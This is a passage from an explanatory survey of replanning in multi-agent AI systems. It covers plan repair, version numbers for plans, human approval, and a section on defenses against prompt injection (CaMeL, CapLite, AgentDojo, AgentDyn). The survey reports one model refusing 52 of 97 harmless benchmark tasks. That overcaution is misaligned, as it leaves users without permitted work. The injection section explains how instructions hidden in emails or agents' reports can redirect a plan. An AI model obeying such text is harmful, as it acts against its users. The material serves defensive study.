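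The percentages don't show how many agents would get stuck forever, since a second or third plan might stay valid for longer. An agent could also avoid getting stuck by planning for a slightly later start, but it would need to predict how long planning would take, which is often hard.

Thomas and colleagues instead compute in advance the best plan for every possible start time. In their example, a delivery robot is waiting for a restaurant to finish a meal. The fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow one 20, but a freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the food is ready before 3:20, the robot should take the fast road. Between 3:20 and 3:30, it should take the slow road. Between 3:30 and 3:40, it should wait for the train to pass. When the food is ready, the robot only has to look up the plan, which took less than a microsecond in their tests.

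Preparing these answers can take a long time. The table shows how often ordinary plans expired before they were ready, and how often the planner could prepare for every start time in the next 100 seconds.

| Map | Plans that expired before they were ready | All start times covered within 30 minutes of computing | All start times covered within 100 seconds of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular rooms joined by long hallways | 0.6% | 60.3% | 34.5% |
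| Randomly placed obstacles | 10.8% | 77.8% | 36.1% |
| Regular rooms | 11.1% | 96.3% | 80.5% |

Preparing in advance worked best on the map of regular rooms, where ordinary plans were most likely to expire. It was hardest on the map with long hallways, where ordinary replanning almost always worked. An agent with little time to prepare might therefore do better with ordinary replanning on such a map.

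A simpler version of their method makes one plan and calculates how long it will remain valid. Doing both took no longer than ordinary planning and was usually slightly faster. An agent with this information would know immediately whether its plan had expired, instead of finding out partway through executing it.

Both methods rely on knowing in advance when the world will change. Similarly, if an airline holds a fare until 6 p.m., a travel agent program could attach that time to its plan and check it before booking. It couldn't calculate an expiry time for a change that nobody had announced.

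## Changing the plan while work is under way

Once triggered, the planner can repair the old plan, changing part of it and keeping the rest, or ignore it and plan from scratch using the current situation and the goal. Either way, the change has no effect until it reaches the executors, some of which may be halfway through steps that the new plan has dropped.

### Repair or a fresh plan

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that in the worst case, modifying a plan is no easier than making a new one, even though repair looks like less work when most of the plan can stay, as in the database move, where the nightly report calls for only one extra step. Repair can even be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it can't accept just any plan that reaches the goal. It also has to make sure that no other solution keeps more of the old plan.

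This result is about the hardest problems a planner could meet, so it doesn't rule out savings on ordinary ones. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, tested this by comparing replanning with a version of the LPG planner that adapts the existing plan. Repair produced plans closer to the original ones, and could do so more efficiently than replanning. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) still cites this finding as a reason to repair plans in areas such as warehouse automation, where outside events or other agents can break a plan's preconditions.

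Fox and colleagues also argued that stability, meaning how similar the new plan is to the old one, is valuable in itself. One reason, given by Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, is that people find it confusing when a trivial upset leads to a radically different plan. Stability also helps when there are several executors, because those whose steps haven't changed can usually carry on. A person who has approved the old plan has less to recheck, too.

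### How far apart two plans are

To measure stability, Fox and colleagues count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan

Suppose the planner learns about the nightly report after step 2 of the database move. The two remaining actions in the old plan are to switch the support tool and delete the old table. The comparison table shows two ways to continue.

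| New plan for the remaining work | Only in the old plan | Only in the new plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the nightly report, switch the support tool, delete the old table | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the old table with a saved query of the same name that reads the copy | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A planner that started from scratch might come up with the saved query. Any program that read from the old table, including a quarterly report that nobody had found yet, would then get its records from the copy. The more stable plan is therefore not always the better one. But the saved query leaves programs relying on the old name, and it wastes the work of any executor that has already started on the support tool.

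The distance ignores the order of actions. A plan that deleted the old table before switching the nightly report would also have a distance of 1. The distance also treats similar actions as completely different. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, replacing a truck with another truck on the same route counts as much as replacing it with a Venetian water bus.

They prefer a measure called normalized compression distance, which depends on how much a compression program can shorten the two plans. If C(*x*) is the compressed size of plan *x*, and C(*xy*) is the compressed size of both plans together, the distance is

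(C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))) / max(C(*x*), C(*y*))

The result is close to 0 if the plans are almost the same, because the second adds little to the compressed text, and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. The distance reflects order and partial similarity, but not whether a change is safe or dangerous. Moving the deletion ahead of the report would still give a small distance.

### Speed and stability in later tests

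Fox and colleagues' repair program could react only to changes that came before the first action. Goldman and colleagues extended it to handle changes during execution and tested it alongside their own program, SHOPFixer, which repairs plans made by the hierarchical planner SHOP3. They used 30 problems about filling orders (Openstacks), 20 about planetary rovers and 20 about satellites. They ran each problem ten times, with a random event that broke something a later action needed.

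When an event makes a fact false, SHOPFixer uses causal links to find the first task that needed the fact, then replans from the larger task that contains it. It leaves actions already carried out unchanged.

Repair was substantially faster than replanning with SHOP3, but with LPG it was clearly faster only on Openstacks. On most of the rover problems, repair and replanning each took about 0.02 seconds, so repair could save little time. On the last rover problem, repair took slightly longer, at 0.05 seconds against 0.04. Repair improved stability more consistently than speed, as repaired plans stayed closer to the originals with both planners.

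Repair can still disturb steps that were fine. When SHOPFixer repairs one task, it loses the detailed plans for later tasks in the same group, even if the event didn't affect them. The tests left out goal changes, such as a cancelled order, partly because Goldman and colleagues had no good way to measure the size of such changes.

Speed probably matters less when the planner is a language model, because it can rewrite a four-step plan in seconds. Keeping the plan stable may matter more, because a model that writes out a whole new plan might reword or reorder steps for no good reason, and the system then has to work out which executors the changes affect. Asking the model for an edit, such as "add this step before the deletion", avoids some of these problems.

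### Loosening the plan in stages

A system doesn't have to choose between repair and replanning in advance. Staged repair tries the smallest change and loosens more of the plan only if that fails. For the database move, the stages could be:

1. **Keep the remaining actions and recompute their details.** If another agent has renamed the copy, the step "switch the support tool to the copy" stays and only the name changes.
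2. **Add or remove a few actions.** The nightly report needs its own switch before the deletion.
3. **Plan from scratch.** If the report belongs to a program that nobody can edit, the planner needs another approach, such as the saved query.

Robotics has several systems of this kind. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026) describes SS-Replan, which at first keeps the order of the remaining actions, the objects they use and the way the robot grips them, and recomputes only positions and movements. If it can't find a plan within a time limit, it relaxes these restrictions. Another system, TAMPER, computes a movement from the robot's actual position after an action to the start of the next planned action.

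Yuan and Holladay's own system, from October 2026, controls a robot arm that has to handle objects to learn about them. To find out whether a mug is movable, for example, it pushes the mug, which may also shift it. The system begins by assuming that every test will turn out well, then corrects the plan as follows:

1. It updates its record of where the objects and the arm are.
2. It simulates the remaining plan and removes actions that can no longer work. If the mug turns out to be fixed in place, the steps for picking it up, carrying it and putting it down all go.
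3. It checks whether the next remaining action can start. A planned push of a can may still make sense although the arm is in the wrong place for it.
4. If the action can't start, the system looks for a bridge, which is a short sequence of new actions that makes it possible. Here, one arm movement is enough. If no bridge leads to that action, the system tries the later ones in turn.
5. If it finds no bridge at all, it plans from scratch.

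The system waits to repair a gap in the plan until execution reaches that point. If it repaired the gap earlier, it might have to redo the repair after learning more.

Yuan and Holladay compared this with a version that planned from scratch at every mismatch. They simulated four tasks at two levels of difficulty, with 20 trials of each task at each level. Repair completed 152 of the 160 trials and planning from scratch completed 145. Nearly all of that difference came from one hard task, which involved moving containers and emptying the full ones.

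The next table gives averages for the hard tasks, over the trials that both versions completed. Each cell shows the average for repair, then the average for planning from scratch.

| Task | Planning time during execution | Total time | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing away movable objects | 54 s / 527 s | 508 s / 903 s | 33.8 / 29.6 |
| Sorting pens by whether they have ink | 14 s / 99 s | 177 s / 271 s | 39.2 / 39.0 |
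| Storing objects in drawers that may be locked | 100 s / 235 s | 410 s / 549 s | 23.1 / 20.2 |
| Moving containers, emptying the full ones | 22 s / 237 s | 128 s / 367 s | 36.1 / 37.7 |

Repair saved a lot of planning time, but the robot carried out more actions with it in six of the eight settings, and between 14% and 37% more in four of those. That is a good trade for a robot that would otherwise stand still for minutes while it plans, but a worse one if every action costs money or is hard to undo. On the easy version of the drawer task, planning from scratch was faster overall, at 146 seconds against 181 for repair.

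In the 152 successful trials, the system had to abandon repair and plan from scratch only 14 times, mostly when few actions were left and it had few places to rejoin the plan. Yuan and Holladay didn't run SS-Replan or TAMPER on these tasks, so the results support reusing a plan but don't show which way of reusing it is best.

Their system can also change the goal. When the mug won't move, the system takes it off the list of objects to clear away. That makes sense for a mug, but the equivalent in the valve purchase would be to settle for one supplier.

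### Web agents that replan once

Most of the evidence on repair comes from conventional planning programs. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, from March 2026, studied replanning by language models. It tested three small models (GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 104 tasks on live websites. The models wrote their plans either in plain English or in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each action has a name, specified objects, preconditions and effects.

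When a plan failed, the model decided whether it was salvageable. If so, the model planned onward from the last successful step. Otherwise, it started over. It could replan only once.

Agents completed more tasks as well as more subgoals, though Gemini 2.5 Flash improved very little. The table details how GPT-5-nano's plans moved away from plans that people had annotated or corrected. All figures are percentages.

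| Comparison with the human plan | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Both results can be true because a plan can look less like a person's and still be easier for the agent to carry out. The human plans were short, averaging about three steps, and GPT-5-nano succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks when given them.

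Splitting a step lowers the share of exact matches, but it often helps the agent. In 68% of cases with English plans and 73% with PDDL, splitting turned a step that the agent couldn't carry out into steps that it could. Exploring a website also reveals obstacles. In one task, the agent had to find deals for an amusement park and repeatedly failed to select the park from a menu. An agent that knows about this problem can plan steps to get around the menu, which a person would have no reason to include in a plan.

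The jump in missing steps for PDDL may come partly from how the researchers compared the plans. If the model called the old plan salvageable, it was told to list only the remaining steps. Steps it had already completed could then count as missing when its list was compared with the human plan. The English plans show no such jump, however, so this explanation works only if, in PDDL, the models continued their old plans more often or followed the instruction more closely.

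It's also unclear how much better plans raised the success rate. Agents replanned after a failure, so each new plan came with a second attempt. If the tasks they had already solved stayed solved, the success rate could hardly fall. A fairer comparison would give some agents a second attempt with the old plan. The study also doesn't measure stability, since a new plan can move away from the human plan while staying close to the agent's old one.

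### When an executor isn't told

In Yuan and Holladay's system, one program plans for a single robot, so a new plan takes effect immediately. Goldman and colleagues assume that every disturbance falls between two actions. Neither condition holds in a system with several executors, where the planner can change the plan in a second while three executors keep following the old one. The planner should therefore tell executors when it changes the plan, for the same reason that an executor should tell its teammates what it discovers.

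Suppose that in the database move, one executor switches billing while another starts on the support tool. The billing executor reports the nightly report to the planner. The finance team owns that report and can't change it until next week, so the planner postpones the move and writes version 2 of the plan:

1. Switch billing back to the old table and copy its new entries there.
2. Next week, overwrite the copy with a fresh one.
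3. Switch billing, the nightly report and the support tool to the fresh copy.
4. Delete the old table.

Nobody tells the support-tool executor that the plan has changed, so it switches the support tool to the existing copy, checks that everything works and returns "done". Billing now writes to the old table while the support tool uses the copy, so a customer who pays in the afternoon still shows up as unpaid when she calls support an hour later. Support staff correct her address during the call, but the correction goes into the existing copy, which the fresh copy overwrites next week.

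None of these steps produces an error. The planner might accept "done" as proof that part of step 3 is complete. The plan distance wouldn't give much warning either. "Switch the support tool" adds nothing to it, because the step appears in both versions and only its timing has changed.

### Version numbers for plans

One remedy is to number the plan's versions. The system attaches the current version number to each task, and the executor includes that number with every result and every change it makes. If a result marked "version 1" arrives after the system has switched to version 2, the system can identify it as belonging to the old plan.

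It shouldn't reject every result from version 1, though. If a sub-agent has been searching for programs that read the old table, its findings are just as useful under version 2. A better rule is to accept an old result if the new plan still includes the same task, with the same instructions and inputs, and calls for it now. The support-tool result fails that test because version 2 schedules the switch for next week and uses a different copy.

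Rejecting the result doesn't reverse the switch. To prevent the switch, the program that changes the support tool's settings has to check the plan version and refuse commands from version 1. This works like a conditional write to a database, except that the version number belongs to the plan instead of a record. Sending executors a message about the new plan is less reliable on its own. If each of 20 executors has an independent 5% chance of missing the message, there is about a 64% chance that at least one continues with the old plan.

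The order of the changeover matters as well. A safe sequence would be:

1. Raise the version number wherever executors make changes, so that commands from the old plan stop working.
2. Give the new number to every task that is still valid, so that its executor can continue.
3. Tell the other executors to stop, or to finish and then wait.
4. Once they have confirmed, start any new step that could conflict with their work.

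Without the second step, even a small repair would halt the whole system. The causal links that show which steps a change affects can also show which executors need to stop. The last step is necessary because a command may already have been running when the number went up. A crashed executor will never confirm, so the system also needs a time limit, after which it inspects what the executor left behind.

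### Cancelling or finishing a task

Stopping a task partway can do more harm than letting it finish, unless the task only reads or searches. Suppose the support tool has one setting for where it reads records and another for where it writes them. If the system stops the executor after it has changed only one, the tool will read from one table and write to the other. It would be safer to let the executor change both settings, then have it change them back.

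| Task under the old plan | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Not started, still needed | Issue it again under the new version. |
| Not started, no longer needed | Remove it. |
| Running, still needed | Let it continue, and pass on any news that affects it. |
| Running, no longer needed, nothing changed yet | Cancel it. |
| Running, no longer needed, partway through a change | Let it reach a safe stopping point, then undo the change if necessary. |
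| Finished, but harmful under the new plan | Offset its effects with a new action. |

Cancellation also depends on how the orchestrator started the task. A sub-agent that exchanges messages with the orchestrator can receive a request to stop at its next turn. If the orchestrator called the sub-agent like a function, the system has to wait for the result or end the process by force.

An executor that is told the plan has changed may still have the old instructions in its context. Clearing its context, as Magentic-One does after each change of plan, helps, but the system then needs a separate log of what the executor had changed to determine what to undo.

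### Undoing completed steps

A compensating action offsets an earlier action without returning the whole system to its earlier state. Step 1 of version 2 qualifies because it also copies back the billing entries made since the move. If the planner instead restored a backup of the old table from before the move, it would lose those entries.

The system should generally undo steps in reverse order, since later steps may rely on earlier ones. If the planner gave up on the move entirely, it would have to switch billing back and recover billing's new entries from the copy before deleting it. Deleting the copy first would delete those entries too.

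Some steps have no good compensation. The company can send customers a correction after a mistaken email, but they will already have read the first one. A signed contract with Birch may allow cancellation only for a fee. Before a risky step runs, the planner should therefore work out how to undo it and how long that will remain possible. It should also account for the fees and other drawbacks of undoing steps when it compares a new plan with the old one.

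Sometimes the easiest way to repair a plan is to leave the completed steps alone. In the original version of the database move, the executor's script for the nightly report did harm because the planner didn't know about it. If the executor had told the planner about the script, the planner could have added it to the plan, kept the old table until finance had changed the nightly report, and then removed the script. Billing could have stayed on the copy, and the support-tool executor could have finished its work as planned.

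## Who may change the plan

Suppose a manager reads and approves the four steps of the database move. The system follows them exactly, and the nightly report fails. A planner free to rewrite the plan could have saved the report, but the system would then have carried out a plan the manager hadn't approved.

People can inspect and approve a fixed plan, and ordinary code can enforce it, but the system can't adjust the plan when it finds new information during execution. Allowing changes removes that limit, but the plan people approved may then no longer describe what the system does.

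### Three arrangements

If the plan is fixed, the planner chooses every action before execution starts. If the system allows limited local changes, executors can adapt their work within preset boundaries. If it allows rewriting, the planner reads the executors' reports and can change any remaining step.

| | Fixed plan | Local changes within limits | Rewriting by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Only through branches that the planner wrote in advance | Executors can change how they do a step, but not the protected actions | Any remaining step can change |
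| Predictability | High, since nothing outside the plan can run | High for protected actions, lower for the rest | Low, unless someone reviews each new version |
| Exposure to false input | It can corrupt the content of an action or select the wrong branch | It can also affect whatever the limits leave open | It can change which actions run |
| Human attention | One review at the start | Setting the limits, then answering requests to exceed them | Repeated reviews, or trust in the planner |

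A fixed plan can still include choices. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes a complete program for operating a computer before it sees the screen. The program checks, for example, whether a cookie banner is visible, then follows the branch written for that case. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for simpler office tasks, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. Agents using them kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

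One branch would have been enough for the database move: "Before step 4, search for other programs that read the old table. If there are any, keep the table and ask." The planner could have written this without information about the nightly report, since it only had to allow for its list of programs being incomplete.

### Planning before reading untrusted text

Agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and some of that text may contain instructions meant to take control of the agent, which is called prompt injection. If an agent replans in response to what it reads, these instructions could change its plan.

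Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One way is for the agent to choose all its actions before reading the text. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant plans to read today's entries and email them to the boss's address. Text in the calendar then cannot add an action or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

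This protection depends on how much the plan specifies. If an assistant commits to using only "find" and "move" but not to particular files, untrusted text could still influence which files it moves and where.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write the plan as a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

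1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and other surroundings, and writes the program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves making sense of untrusted text, a second model without access to tools reads it.
3. The result goes into a variable. The program can pass the variable to later steps, but the planning model never sees what is in it.
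4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before each tool call, such as a rule against emailing private data to outsiders.

The third step protects the plan but removes the feedback channel. In the database move, the program could store the nightly report's name in a variable and still delete the table, unless it had a branch for that case.

### What the protection costs

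Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this cost on a version of AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent security with 97 tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel. They divided the tools among sub-agents under an orchestrator. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without an attack. The last column shows how often attacks succeeded against agents with no added defense.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL in each agent | Attacks that succeeded with no defense |
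|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the harmless tasks, so its first two figures cover only the other 45.

Across these four models and a fifth, CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. For the two strongest models, the share fell little or not at all, and they lost some ability to complete tasks. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe without a defense, since the test's attacks may be too weak. They cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. For such models, the main argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

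Most of the task failures happened because the program committed to a plan before seeing the data. In a separate test on industrial equipment, some sub-agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The orchestrator's program had no check for this and continued, much as the valve orchestrator did with Alder's delivery time.

AgentDojo probably understates how much a fixed plan limits the tasks an agent can complete. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. CaMeL solved none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison, while three of those models solved between 52% and 60% without a defense. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks,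 because its planner couldn't work out the whole flow of data in advance.

These models are older, and a stronger planner might write better branches. Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan, so the score of zero also doesn't show how often a fixed plan would fail in ordinary work. The AgentDojo results suggest that CaMeL also fails for reasons other than its fixed plan. GPT-5.5 solved 13 fewer tasks with CaMeL, and by Li and colleagues' count, at most six of those required a change of plan.

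CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

### Letting part of the plan adapt

An agent can often change which information it looks up with little risk, so one compromise is to fix in advance only the actions that change something. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) does this. A planner that sees only the request lists these actions, leaving blanks for details to look up. The agent then chooses its own lookups, up to a limit of ten. Before each action, ordinary code checks that the recipient, amount, object or destination appears in the user's request. If it doesn't, the system asks the user.

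On 15 open-weight models, most of them small, none of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 29% of the tasks under attack, compared with 27% for CaMeL and 50% without a defense. It used about 17,000 tokens per task, while CaMeL used 94,000, partly because small models often wrote programs that didn't run.

In 43% of the cases where CapLite failed without being attacked, the list lacked an action the task needed. The same would happen in the database move. The agent could find the nightly report while searching, but it couldn't add a step to switch it. It would then delete the old table, because the user had named it in the request.

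Other systems check each departure from the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares actions with a reference plan based only on the user's request, and permits a departure if it detects no malicious intent. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict at each step which tools it might plausibly use next. The system counts the use of an unexpected tool as evidence when it audits the action, but doesn't automatically forbid it. Both systems allow the agent to act on what it discovers, but their protection depends on judging unexpected actions correctly.

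A third possibility is to let the agent replan and train it to resist injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) describes such training. The Qwen3.6-27B model solved 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with it, the same number as without it. In one task, the trained model found that a user's new shoes had a rating of 3.2 and bought a better pair within the budget. This was easier than the database move, because the user had said what to do if the rating was below 4.0. The training made attacks much less successful, but it can't guarantee that all of them will fail.

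### When a report can change the plan

An executor's finding may contain untrusted text even if the executor is honest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in every agent didn't fully protect the group. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent's result became part of another agent's instructions, and the second agent treated it as the user's words.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against it, but GPT-5.5's task success fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. More generally, information shouldn't become more trusted just because one agent has passed it to another.

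This is a problem for feedback channels like PORCHESTRA's, where sub-agents copy tool output word for word as evidence. The orchestrator can judge the evidence for itself, but it also reads anything an outsider may have written in it. If it never reads the evidence, it can't respond to a discovery that nobody anticipated.

A narrower report reduces the risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting what a model that reads untrusted text can return, for example to yes or no. In the database move, the executor could answer the question "Does anything else read the old table?" A false "no" could lead the system to delete a table that someone still needs, so the system could let an unverified report postpone the deletion but never authorize it. An attacker could still stall the work with false "yes" answers, and a "yes" wouldn't identify which program the planner needs to switch.

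### Four scouts, one of them lying

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment tested whether an agent could learn which reports to trust when one of its four scouts was a liar. In each run, the agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. The scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules. One averaged everyone's reports, and the other discarded the liar's reports once they had contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the performance of an ideal agent that knew who was lying. At high rates of lying, Mythos 5 was right about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the Sonnet models.

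The test gave the agents repeated decisions and overlapping reports, but a planner often has neither. In the valve purchase, only one sub-agent researched Birch, so no other report could have contradicted a false one. Before an irreversible step, the planner can create some overlap by ordering another check.

The second check should use a different method, because agents built on the same model tend to behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. Two copies of a model might search the same folders and miss the same program. If the first check searched the code, searching the database's query log would be a better second check than searching the code again.

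Reports therefore need evidence and a known source. For the old table, a useful report would record which executor searched, where and when it searched, and the query it used, so that ordinary code can run the query again. The system, not the agent, should attach the source, since an agent repeating false information could also misstate where it came from. A job schedule that only engineers can edit deserves more trust than an email from outside the company.

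### When approval no longer applies

Human approval can go stale just as a plan can. The manager approved deleting the old table because she believed only billing and the support tool read it. When the executor found that the nightly report also read it, her approval no longer had a sound basis, even though the plan had not changed.

An approval should record the plan version, the assumptions the approver relied on, and an expiry date. The expiry date is needed because conditions can change without anyone noticing. For example, if the planner postpones deleting an old table by a week, somebody may start using the table in the meantime.

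The system should ask again if a change:

- adds an action with lasting effects
- changes who or what an action affects, or raises an amount
- removes a check, a backup or a way to undo a step
- contradicts an assumption behind the approval.

Extra searches, retries and most delays don't need a new approval. A change should void approval only for the steps it affects. If switching the nightly report required the manager to review the billing step again, she would have more to read but nothing new to decide.

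CapLite's checks automatically cover much of the second item, but not dates or the text of messages. Moving the deletion from next month to tonight could do more harm than many changes of recipient, and an email to the right customer can contain a promise nobody approved.

### Why asking every time doesn't work

Someone with 20 minutes a day for approvals can spend four minutes on each of five requests, but only six seconds on each of 200. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They don't measure how often this happens, but asking for approval too often could plausibly cause it.

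People may also not understand what they are approving. A request to run a file command can mean little to someone who isn't a computer expert, and a long email is harder to check through a voice assistant than on a screen. Even a careful person can miss something hidden in the content.

Frequent questions also create pressure to turn them off. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. That makes sense in a test where nobody can answer, but an impatient user might give the same instruction.

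A better approach is to collect related questions and ask them before the next step that is hard to undo. The request should show what has changed since the last approval and the evidence for that change. In the database move, the agent would ask one question before the deletion instead of one after every search.

### Requests for more tools or a wider task

An executor that asks for new tools or a wider task is asking for permission to do things the original plan may not have allowed. In PORCHESTRA, the sub-agent looking for Greenland's population received a tool for running code and used it to find the answer. That tool could do far more than search an archive. If the executor later reads a malicious page, it still has the permissions it received for the earlier problem.

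Refusing all such requests would make many tasks impossible. One defense in AgentDyn chose the tools at the start and blocked the rest. With this defense, GPT-4o completed 8% of the tasks, compared with 53% without a defense, because the defense often blocked tools that became necessary later.

An agent's own model may misjudge what it should be allowed to do. Xu and colleagues tested a system called Progent, in which the model writes its own access rules and updates them as it works. Attacks succeeded with 14 of the 15 models, yet the rules also blocked 25% to 77% of the changes agents tried to make during attacks. Most of these models were small, so frontier models might do better.

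The planner can grant extra steps or another read-only search if the task stays the same. A request for access that lets an executor change something new should go to a person or a rule that the agents can't edit. The permission should cover one purpose and expire when the task ends. If the billing executor asks to edit finance's nightly report, for example, someone in finance should decide.

### Does anyone read the plan?

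Nadeem (2026) argues in *Plan mode is dead* that detailed plan review no longer serves its purpose in software development. Nadeem built a coding app, Nuanced, on the idea that a person and an agent should agree on a detailed written plan before the agent starts work. Early users showed little interest in the plans, which were long, AI-generated and hard to read. The developers added a guided tour of the important parts, but this gave users even more to read.

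Nadeem thinks plans used to give agents precise instructions and help people understand what they were building. Better models now need fewer instructions, but people's understanding matters more than ever. Nadeem doubts that a plan written in advance is the right way to provide it. People often learn what they want by trying something, but Nuanced made them finish thinking before they could start building.

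This is one developer's experience with one product, but it is a good reason not to rely on people reading long plans. It is a weaker reason to do without plans, because code can enforce a plan that nobody has read closely, as CapLite does with its list of actions. Del Rosario and colleagues also value a complete plan in fields such as finance, where someone has to audit the work.

Trying things out is also safer in software development, because developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. It may be impossible to undo a payment or the deletion of a customer table. The manager doesn't need to read a long document about the database move, but she should see one sentence before step 4: "This will permanently delete the old table, on the assumption that nothing still reads it."

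### A rule for the database move

The right to make a change should depend on how much harm it could do and how easily someone could undo it. For the database move, the company could use these rules:

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Retry a command, correct a mistyped name or search more widely | The executor, which reports what it did |
| Put the deletion on hold | Any executor or the planner, immediately |
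| Add a temporary workaround, such as the script that copies billing entries back | The planner, which also adds a step to remove it |
| Reorder the switches or add another search | The planner |
| Switch the nightly report to the new table | The planner if the approval covers every program that reads the old table, otherwise the person responsible for the report |
| Give an executor access to another team's system | A person on that team |
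| Release the hold and delete the old table | The manager, after seeing the results of a recent search |
| Keep the old table permanently or abandon the move | The manager |

Under these rules, the executor on step 2 would have put the deletion on hold and reported what it found. The planner could have approved the script as a temporary fix and asked finance to change the nightly report. The deletion tool itself should enforce the hold by running only if the manager has approved the current version of the plan. If she doesn't answer, the old table stays, and the company pays a little more for storage.
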